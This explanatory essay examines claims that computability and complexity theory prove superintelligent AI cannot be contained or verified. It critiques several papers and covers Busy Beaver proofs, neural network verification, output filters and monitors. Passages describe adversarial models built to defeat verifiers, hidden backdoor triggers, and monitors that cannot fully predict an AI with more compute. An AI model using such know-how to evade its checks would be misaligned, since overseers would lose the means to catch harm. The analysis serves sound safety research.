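An argument can define its terms exactly and apply a theorem correctly but still reach the wrong conclusion, because the theorem is about all programs and the conclusion is about one. The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is a good example. Its main proof is short and correct, and most of the disagreement is about what the proof covers.

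### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues start generously, by supposing that someone could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language. They then split containment into two functions:

- Harm(*R*, *D*) takes a program *R* and an input *D*, always finishes, and returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm, blocks the run if the answer is TRUE, and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

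The proof that Harm cannot exist uses the same reduction as the earlier DELETE example. The program HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) runs the Turing machine *T* on the input *I*, which harms nobody because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. It then calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people in finite time. So HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*. A program that computed Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No program can compute Control either, since anyone could work out Harm's answer from whether Control allowed the run.

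Control has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A checker that blocked all harmful runs and some harmless ones would not contradict the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues object to the extreme version, in which people isolate the AI completely and lose its benefits, but there are many options between blocking every run and sorting every run perfectly.

So far *R* is an arbitrary program. To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything such a machine can run, and that its language contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

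These abilities are not enough by themselves. An *R* could simulate any machine on any input, print the result, and never call HarmHumans(), even though its language has that instruction. This *R* seems to meet both parts of the assumption, yet Harm(*R*, *D*) is FALSE for every *D*. The question is undecidable for a single *R* only if the harm depends on the outcome of an arbitrary simulated computation, as it does in HaltHarm. HaltHarm is one program, and no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether it will do harm on that input. But nobody needs such an algorithm to decide whether to switch HaltHarm on, because it harms people on some inputs and is therefore unsafe.

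### From an error rate to "impossible to control"

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a fairly modest practical conclusion. In the best case, they write, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. They compare containment to checking source code, which is also incomputable in general, though approximate solutions have brought progress. They add that billions of programs already run without formal guarantees, and that people are confident for all practical purposes that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence, but accept that the question cannot be answered with computability theory.

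*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, states that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Further down, it correctly makes the weaker claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. It leaves out the error rate, which is a serious omission because a tiny error rate would call for very different policies than a complete lack of control.

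In the release, co-author Iyad Rahwan says the problem is that people could not tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. A deadline would remove this ambiguity. For example, the AI could stay off unless the checker clears it within an hour. Some safe systems would never run, but no harmful system would run merely because the checker was slow.

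An error rate is the proportion of programs in some collection that a checker gets wrong, so a rate for all programs implies very little about one AI. Some collections don't force a checker to make any errors. For example, if the collection is a single program that someone has proved safe, the error rate is zero.

### The order of the quantifiers

Say that a program defeats a verifier if the verifier gives the wrong answer about it or never answers. Then compare two claims:

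1. For every verifier, some program defeats it.
2. Some program defeats every verifier.

Turing's and Rice's theorems prove the first claim. The second is false, although the two differ only in the order of "every" and "some". Similarly, for every whole number there is some larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Undecidability is never a property of a single program. For any one program, either a verifier that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Both verifiers are useless, because people want a good reason to believe the verdict, such as a proof. The program might be so complicated that nobody ever finds a proof, and a given theory may not even contain one, but that would be a fact about the people looking or about the theory rather than a case of undecidability.

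The proof of the first claim uses the verifier to build a program on which the verifier fails. In the halting proof, *D* contains the checker *H*, so *D* can only be written once *H* exists. If the designers of *H* then add a line giving the right answer for *D*, the new checker gets *D* right but fails on a different program, built from the new checker. Repeating this never produces a single program on which every checker fails.

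Careful writers can blur the difference too. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly define a solution as one algorithm that answers every instance of a problem, but they then say Turing's result means that "not every program can be predicted to halt (or not)". A reader could easily conclude from this that there is some program whose halting nobody can ever predict.

Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) moves from a claim about every program to a claim about individual programs. The essay is about whether a language model will ever output a sentence advocating violence. For any Turing machine *T* and input *x*, it describes a language model that simulates *T* on *x*, writes a harmless sentence for each step, and writes a violent sentence if *T* halts. It correctly concludes that no oracle can judge every model, because such an oracle would solve the halting problem. The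 essay then calls it a "mathematical fact" that preventing language models from outputting such sentences is impossible, which does not follow. A model that can only pick its replies from a list of a thousand polite sentences will never advocate violence, and a person could check the list in an afternoon. The essay also defends work that makes bad behaviour less likely, and admits that most researchers are not aiming for perfection.

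### Particular programs and restricted classes

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replies to Alfonseca and colleagues. It accepts that no procedure can check every possible program, but objects that engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is quite predictable. The reply compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code in a style that makes it easier to verify, and they have verified whole operating systems this way.

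This answers the main theorem, but not the added assumption that a superintelligence can run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that people could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out for a reason.

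The reply is right that an AI need not run arbitrary code, but developers may want it to. Melo and colleagues cite a classification by Margaret Mitchell and others in which agents at the highest level, called fully autonomous, create and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Such an agent comes close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume. Its developers can still restrict what the code can do, even if nobody has read it, for example by running it for a limited time on a machine with no network connection.

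Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricting programs and rejected the idea, writing that restricted classes of programs and inputs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that people would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language, that it would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change do not fit within the limits that formal verification imposes.

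The point about languages is weak, because one can also write the program that only returns HELLO in a Turing-complete language. The point about inputs is better, since nobody could test a system on every possible state of the world, but a proof does not have to go through the inputs one at a time. For example, a machine could read any amount of sensor data, work out a drug dose by any method, and reduce the result to 10 milligrams if it is higher. Without knowing anything about the data or the method, one can prove that the machine never orders a dose above 10 milligrams. The method could even be an arbitrary program, because if it runs forever, the machine orders nothing.

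So a restricted class can contain very capable programs if the restriction is on the last step rather than on the reasoning before it. This kind of proof establishes something much narrower than "never harms humans", since 10 milligrams could be the wrong dose. The third reason, that no available technique can verify a system fit to deal with an epidemic, is the most serious and may well be true. But it is a claim about the techniques of 2021 and the demands of epidemics, and it needs its own evidence.

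### What happened to the forty undecided machines

To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues use the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. Take all Turing machines with *n* internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and start each on a tape full of 0s. Some halt and some run forever. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting ones takes. (Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape, which gives a second version of the problem.)

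No algorithm computes *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because an *n*-state machine still running after *S*(*n*) steps will never stop. Mathematicians had found the first four values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, by 1983. For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out a machine that takes longer to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues, citing a list by the programmer Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, reported that about 40 five-state machines were believed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2003 Georgiev published a program that, according to bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, was claimed to decide all five-state machines except 43.

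In 2024 an online group of volunteers proved that *S*(5) is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. After removing duplicates and irrelevant variants, the group had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The halting ones were easy, because a computer could run them until they stopped. For the others, the group wrote "deciders", algorithms that each settle the question for some family of machines.

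Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, its position and the contents of its tape. The set must include the starting configuration, contain no configuration in which the machine halts, and have no step that leads out of it. If such a set exists, the machine stays inside it and never halts. The set can be much larger than the group of configurations the machine visits, which often makes it easier to describe. Proofs that software is safe often use the same idea, with unsafe configurations in place of halting ones.

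The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, and each of these needed its own proof. All thirteen were either among Skelet's 43 or among machines he had marked as easy to prove by hand. One of them settles into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 10^51 steps, so running it would never have revealed this. The proof for the last one settled, Skelet #17, took almost 7,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Coq also checked the whole result, including that the group had not missed any machine.

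No algorithm decides halting for all machines, but each of these 181 million machines now has a proved answer. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this possibility, noting that incomputability does not prevent anyone from finding the answer for a given *n*, and only means that the method must become more complex without limit as *n* grows.

It is also possible to determine whether some much larger machines halt. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. The Wall Street Journal's *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) recounts that mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude, which means that the 744-state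 machine never halts. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and has passed several independent checks.

Other machines are small, yet nobody knows whether they halt. One with six states, which the volunteers named Antihydra, starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* estimates that the chance of this is less than one in 10^28,000,000,000 if odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails. Nobody has proved that the machine never halts, and the question resembles other problems about repeated multiplication by 3/2 that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. At the end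 of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 undecided six-state machines, treating equivalent machines as one.

In March 2026, a volunteer used the AI model Claude to prove that the last 140 undecided programs in a related Busy Beaver problem never halt, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that inspecting a superintelligent machine must be harder than this, because even the busy beavers are far simpler than ordinary AI programs. But the Busy Beaver problem is about the hardest machines of each size, and a large program can be easy to check, such as one with a million instructions that prints a million fixed words. CSER's reply, however, goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed Antihydra, and nobody has yet worked out whether it halts, though it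 may be predictable in principle.

### Building a system that can be checked

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and ask what kind of AI would escape it. They first explain the result with a verifier that reads the code of a model and of the judge, the function that approves or rejects outputs, and reports whether the model is aligned on every input. An adversarial model contains a copy of this verifier and runs the copy on the judge's code and its own. This involves no paradox, because a program can obtain its own code by copying it from the computer's memory. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives a bad output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only approved outputs. The verifier is therefore wrong about at least one model. Rice's theorem is the formal version of this argument.

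They recommend designing models so that somebody can check them, rather than building a model and then trying to check it. Their proposal has three parts.

If a finite set of components is proved to have the desired property, and a finite set of ways of combining them is proved to preserve it, then all of the infinitely many systems built this way have the property too. This clearly works for halting. A standard neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple functions that each take a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers also finishes in a fixed time. Whether it works for alignment is less clear, because two harmless outputs can be harmful together, as when one gives the ingredients of a poison and the other gives the quantities. Melo and colleagues plan to apply the method to language models but have not yet done so.

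A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But when the model runs in a loop as an agent, limiting each reply doesn't limit the whole run. Melo and colleagues suggest two ways to make the whole system halt. One is a counter that stops it, and the other is a utility function *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is better because it works whatever the model is trying to do. The penalty gives a system a reason to stop only if the system really maximises *U*, and whether a trained system does so is the inner alignment problem again.

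Melo and colleagues also claim that once halting is decidable, other non-trivial properties are decidable too. That requires more than decidable halting. Even among programs that halt on every input, no algorithm can determine which ones ever return 7, because there are infinitely many inputs to try. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their own example by fixing the input at *L* bits, which leaves 2^*L* cases, though they concede that checking them all would be intractable.

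The third part avoids the need to check the model by using a filter, which runs the judge on each output. If the judge approves the output, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with a standard output that the judge is known to approve. If the model and the judge always finish, the whole system satisfies the judge on every input. The proof takes one line, and the guarantee holds even if somebody trained the model to be malicious.

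All the difficulty is now in the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to write a function that recognises bad outputs, which is the outer alignment problem. If the output is itself a program and "bad" means that it would do harm when run, Rice's theorem applies to the judge, which then has to reject some harmless programs to catch all the harmful ones. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many. The system also needs an acceptable standard output for every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car at full speed on a motorway has no equally safe way to do nothing.

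### Programs that nobody wrote to be proved

Defenders of the impossibility arguments can fairly reply that people wrote the verified programs with a proof in mind, and nobody builds a modern AI system that way. Its developers choose an architecture and a training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nothing in that process favours a network whose good behaviour has a short proof, so the verified programs give little reassurance that a trained network's good behaviour can be proved.

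The Busy Beaver project supports this reply to some extent. Blanchard and colleagues describe their hardest machines as "algorithms in the wild", which people found by exploring rather than by engineering. These machines have only five states and two symbols, yet it took decades to settle whether some of them halt. General methods handled all but thirteen of the 181 million machines, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because most small machines do something dull, whereas developers select AI systems for their ability to do complicated things.

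Still, this is an argument about difficulty. It depends on how training works and on how good people and AI systems become at finding proofs, and both can change. Undecidability does not strengthen it. A standard trained network always finishes its calculation, so the halting problem does not arise for a single output. The difficulty is in describing the function that the network computes.

The reply is also much stronger for some guarantees than for others. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat. Training does not ensure that its output lies between 0 and 1, but a final step that clips the output to that range does, whatever the rest of the network computes. They want researchers to put more effort into designing such guarantees before training, rather than relying only on interpreting networks afterwards. That seems sensible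 for any property that a small, simple component can enforce. Nobody knows how to write such a component for "does not harm humans", so the developer still has to find out what the trained network will do.

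## Ask whether the argument needs an infinite machine

Undecidability depends on the unlimited tape of Turing's machine, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^*M* possible states, so running it for 2^*M* + 1 steps settles whether it halts. The same reasoning applies to the machine confined to 500 squares of tape.

The proofs require only that memory and input length have no limit set in advance. Nothing has to be actually infinite, because a program that halts has used only a finite stretch of tape. Anyone who applies undecidability to an AI system has to explain why a machine without such limits is a fair model of that system.

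### Checking every prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Suppose a model has 100,000 possible tokens and a window of one million. The number of full-length prompts is then

100,000^1,000,000 = (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

For each prompt, the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for every token it produces. If the developer limits the length of replies and makes the model always pick its highest-scoring token, the question "does any prompt make this model return the word DELETE?" is decidable, because there are finitely many prompts and one can try them all.

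Nobody will ever test every possible prompt. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom were a computer that tested 10^20 prompts per second for 10^20 seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe, together they would test 10^120 prompts, a negligible fraction of the total.

However, a developer can add a filter that removes the word DELETE from every reply. This ensures that no reply contains the word, without the developer having to try all 10^5,000,000 prompts.

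Melo and colleagues expect the objection that real computers are finite. They answer that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which takes a still larger one to check, and so on without end. They are wrong about memory. A checker needs *M* bits to copy the smaller computer's memory and about *M* more for a counter that goes up to 2^*M*, so roughly twice the memory is enough. The problem is time, because the checker may have to run for about 2^*M* steps. Melo and colleagues make a stronger point when they add that a limit on steps is only useful if it is tractable, and suggest something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000.

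### Agents with external memory

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) accepts that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. But many developers now run models in a loop as agents, which can write notes to files and read them back. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules plus an unlimited tape, so if the model can reliably act as the table and the files can grow without limit, the agent can run any algorithm.

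The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing Google model, given an external memory and a fixed set of prompts, could reproduce the steps of a small universal Turing machine. The machine's table is short enough to check the model's reply for every entry.

Other proofs use no files and instead let the model reread its own output. Agarwal cites four papers, from 2020 to 2025, that prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are Turing-complete under various conditions. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a further proof, by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues, for transformers with softmax attention, the kind language models use. These proofs allow text of unlimited length, and some also allow numbers of unlimited precision. Most show only that suitable weights exist, and a trained model may not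 have them.

No algorithm can determine, for every possible content of a universal agent's files, whether the agent will ever return DELETE. But even a machine with a handful of states can be universal if it has an unlimited tape, so this limit implies little about how capable or dangerous an agent is.

Strictly speaking, an agent on real hardware is still finite. But the unlimited model seems to describe it better when nobody has set a limit on its memory, or when the limit is too large to matter, as with an agent that can rent more storage whenever it runs out. A proof of safety in the unlimited model also holds for the real system, provided that running out of memory only makes the agent stop. For example, an agent that would never return DELETE with unlimited memory won't return it with limited memory either. Proofs of undecidability don't apply to the real system, because once memory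 is limited, some algorithm can decide the question. The remaining issue is how long that algorithm takes.

### The diagonal argument with a time limit

To decide whether a program *p*, given its own text as input, halts within *t* steps, one can run it on that input for *t* steps. A version of Turing's argument shows that no method that is always right can be much faster.

1. Suppose a program *H* answers this question correctly for every *p* and always finishes in well under *t* steps.
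2. Build a program *D* that takes a text *p* and calls *H*. If *H* outputs "halts within *t* steps", *D* loops forever. If *H* outputs "does not", *D* stops at once.
3. Run *D* on its own text. If *H* outputs "halts within *t* steps", *D* never halts, so *H* was wrong. If *H* outputs "does not", *D* stops after *H*'s running time plus a few steps, which is still under *t*, so *H* was wrong again.

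So *H* must take about *t* steps or more on some program. The question can be very short compared with the number of steps needed to answer it, because a number like 10^30 takes only 31 digits to write.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It states that computers given sufficiently more time can solve yes-or-no problems that they could not solve before. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps on inputs of length *n*, but no algorithm solves them in *n*² steps. The theorem rests on no unproved assumption, which is unusual for a result about running times.

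No exact checker for all programs that run for up to *t* steps can be reliably much faster than the programs themselves. This is the defensible version of Melo and colleagues' reply, and one could fairly cite it to argue that a monitor using much less compute than an AI can't predict that AI perfectly.

But the proof works only if *D* has time to run *H*. If the checker gets a hundred times as much computation as the AI, *D* can't finish running it within *t* steps, so there is no contradiction. The proof also doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "unsure", or one that has to deal with only one particular AI.

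### What NP-hard and PSPACE-hard rule out

Arguments about finite systems mostly rely on complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning at most *n*^*k* steps on an input of length *n*, for some fixed *k*. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of conditions can be set to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Each condition has three parts, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". An assignment that works is a short proof of a "yes" answer because it is easy to check against every condition, even though finding one may be hard.

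A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. A hard problem that is also in the class is complete for it.

| Label | Covers every problem solvable with | What it rules out | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hard | Short, quickly checkable proofs of "yes" | A polynomial-time method that is right on every case | P ≠ NP |
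| PSPACE-hard | A polynomial amount of memory | The same | P ≠ PSPACE |
| EXPSPACE-hard | An exponential amount of memory | The same, and any method that uses only polynomial memory | None |

Nearly all researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption, because it follows from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP.

Deciding whether an agent's program with *M* bits of memory will ever return DELETE is a PSPACE-complete problem. It's probably harder than the problems in NP because a "yes" may have no short proof. The only evidence might be a run of 2^*M* steps.

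None of these labels implies that a particular case is hard. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with millions of variables, because the ones that come up in practice have structure that a program can exploit. Exponential growth also doesn't always make a problem impractical at realistic sizes. A method that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps is exponential, but it needs only about a thousand steps for *n* = 10,000.

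### How hard it is to verify a neural network

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) explains that many verification tasks amount to asking whether some input makes the model behave in a specified way. If the behaviour is unsafe, showing that no such input exists verifies the model.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the inputs have to lie in a limited range and the property is a simple linear one. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Once we know which units are on, the rest is linear arithmetic and quick to solve, but *n* units can have up to 2^*n* on-off combinations. The units can also encode logic. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 exactly when at least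 one of them is 1. This is the "or" of a 3-SAT condition, so a network can represent a whole 3-SAT problem.

The solver that Katz and colleagues published with this proof handled networks with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN compute, layer by layer, a range that contains each unit's value. The ranges are wider than necessary, so these tools may fail to certify a safe network, but they never certify an unsafe one. They can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to prove that small changes to one image don't change its label. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the properties people care about are much broader. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, and these study robustness to small changes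 of this kind.

How hard a transformer is to verify depends a lot on what it is allowed to do. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers that read an input of any length once and accept or reject it. In their model, attention picks out a single earlier or later position instead of averaging over many. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, even if its numbers have fixed precision.

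The proof uses small transformers that accept only extremely long inputs. In one example, the input must list all sixteen four-digit binary numbers in order, each followed by a letter, and only certain letters may follow one another. Adding a fifth digit would double the length of the list but make the transformer only slightly larger. Lists like this can represent the tape of a Turing machine, and Bergsträßer and colleagues use them to make transformers count up to 2^(2^*N*), where *N* is roughly the size of the description. For *N* = 6, this is more than 10^19.

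These transformers accept inputs of unlimited length and the problem is still decidable, so unlimited input is not enough for undecidability. The problem becomes undecidable when a model can also write and reread unlimited text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all such problems are undecidable for transformers with a decoder, the part that generates text. The EXPSPACE result also doesn't apply to a model with a context window of a million tokens, because the enormous inputs don't fit. For such a model, a bad prompt is a short proof that the model is unsafe, since anyone can run the model on it. The question of whether a bad prompt exists is therefore in NP, which can still be hard in the worst case but is much easier than EXPSPACE.

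### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* is the most ambitious attempt to prove alignment impossible using results about finite systems. It starts from the reasonable premise that as AI systems become more capable they can do more damage, so society will tolerate a smaller chance of catastrophe and the acceptable error rate will approach zero. The paper then offers five groups of theorems that are supposed to show that a safe system is impossible to find, check, learn from data or store in a network, and that training for capability works against safety.

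The first of these theorems states that the weights that make a ReLU network robustly safe have measure zero among all possible weights. This means they take up no volume, as a line drawn on a sheet of paper takes up no area, so randomly chosen weights would be robustly safe with probability zero. The proof defines a network's margin as the smallest distance between any input and the boundary where the network's behaviour changes from safe to unsafe, and calls the network robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. According to the proof, the margin changes continuously with the weights, and a small change to any safe network's weights can push its margin below ε.

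This contradicts the continuity. If a network's margin is above ε, sufficiently small changes to the weights will keep it above ε, so the network is surrounded by a ball of safe networks with positive volume. The argument works only for networks whose margin is exactly ε.

A network with one unit illustrates this. Suppose it outputs max(0, *wx* + *b*) for inputs *x* between 0 and 1, and any output above 0 is unsafe. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −2, the output is 0 until *x* reaches 2, so the margin is 1. If *w* varies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* between −2.1 and −1.9, the boundary stays above *x* = 1.72, so every one of these networks is safe with a margin of at least 0.7. They fill a square of area 0.04 in the plane of *w* and *b*.

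The paper's own experiment also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) meet the paper's safety threshold. The paper presents this as support, but if safe policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost surely never find one. Safe policies may well be rare, but that would be a reason to search for them with a better method than random sampling, such as training.

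Much of the rest of the paper depends on this theorem, including the arguments that a training run will never meet the safe set and that no finite amount of data can guarantee safety. Another theorem is supposed to extend the results from perfect safety to small error rates, but its proof treats the policies with an error rate below, say, 1% as a subset of those with an error rate below 0.1%, when the reverse is true.

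The theorem about checking is more defensible. Its proof turns a logical formula with *m* variables into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. If the policy is unsafe, it fails on at least one of the 2^*m* inputs, so telling it apart from a perfectly safe one is coNP-hard for any error tolerance below 2^−*m*. The tolerance of 10^−9 that critical systems need is below 2^−*m* only if *m* is at most 29. There are then at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For more complex systems the theorem doesn't cover a tolerance of 10^−9, although the paper claims that it does "for any sufficiently complex system". About three billion random tests of such a system without a failure would give 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10^−9.

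Random tests provide little assurance if someone is looking for the failures. The paper defends worst-case analysis on roughly these grounds, arguing that a capable AI with bad goals would seek out edge cases. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input. But coNP-hardness concerns the hardest *systems* to verify, and developers can choose to build one that is easier to verify.

The defence is more convincing if the AI, or whoever trained it, is deliberately making it hard to check. The paper describes a policy with a cryptographically hidden trigger, but about half of all inputs set it off, so ten random tests would have a 99.9% chance of exposing it. A trigger that responds only to one secret password would be a problem for any verifier that must be right every time. A sound verifier could still refuse to certify a system containing such code.

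### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time (if P ≠ NP), but it does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. The problem could take an intermediate number of steps, such as 2^√*n*. To rule this out, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs 2^(*cn*) steps. A stronger version, SETH, concerns conditions with more than three parts.

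Both are false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation by one of the company's models. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

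The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which is enough to refute ETH, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial. P versus NP therefore remains open. Fortnow also points out that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. They have only lost their support:

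| Claim | Rests on | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm decides halting | A proof | Stands |
| An exact check of whether programs halt within *t* steps takes about *t* steps | The diagonal argument with a time limit | Stands |
| Verifying fixed-precision transformers on inputs of any length is EXPSPACE-complete | A proof | Stands |
| No polynomial-time method verifies every ReLU network exactly | NP-hardness and P ≠ NP | Stands, still assuming P ≠ NP |
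| To find *k* mutually connected points in a network of *n*, nothing does much better than trying every group of *k* | ETH | Unsupported, may be true |

The new algorithm affects an impossibility argument about AI if the argument claims that verification time must grow exponentially, or cites a specific exponential bound. *The Alignment Trap* plots verification time as an exponential curve and warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe. Its coNP-completeness result does not imply exponential growth. The new algorithm rules out such growth for the policies that the paper's proof builds from formulas, because it checks them in less than exponential time in the length of the formula.

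The refutation does not automatically make other hard problems easier. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2^*n* steps because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network's arithmetic into 3-SAT also adds many variables, so verifiers may gain nothing even in theory.

In practice they gain nothing for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its fastest version is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

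## Check that the proof and the conclusion concern the same property

Even if a theorem is correct and applies to a realistic system, a paper may use it to support a conclusion about a different property. For example, the proof might be about whether a checker can verify a statement, and the conclusion about whether an attacker can get past a filter. Words like "secure" and "aligned" make the change easy to miss because they can refer to either property.

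There is a simple test for this:

1. Copy out the sentence that the author proves, with every symbol replaced by its definition.
2. Copy out the sentence that the author concludes.
3. Look for a system for which the first sentence is true and the second is false.

One such system is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow. It can be tiny or useless, because a claim about all systems covers those too. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason. Two articles from 2026 are good practice cases, because the authors' institutions announced both results as mathematical proofs.

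### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

The first article relies on a version of incompleteness that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs *x*. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of results, so the list's complexity is close to a million.

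There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of at most *n* bits, and each outputs at most one string. So for any *n*, all but finitely many strings have a complexity above *n*. Chaitin showed that a theory can almost never prove this about a particular string:

**For every consistent, effectively listed theory that contains enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that the theory proves "*K*(*x*) > *L*" for no string *x*.**

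To see why, consider a program that goes through the theory's proofs one by one until it finds one that ends in "*K*(*x*) > 20,000" for some *x*, then outputs that *x*. Suppose the number 20,000 takes up 15 bits of the program and the rest takes up 10,000. If the program found such a proof, a program of 10,015 bits would output *x*, although the proof concludes that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer does. The theory can prove what a finished run outputs, so it would prove both the statement and its negation. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof, and the program searches forever.

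Yet examples are easy to produce. If you flip a coin 20,020 times, the resulting sequence has a complexity above 20,000 with a probability of more than 99.999%. As with Gödel's sentence, a stronger theory can prove some of the statements that the original theory can't. These statements are all about how far a string can be compressed.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

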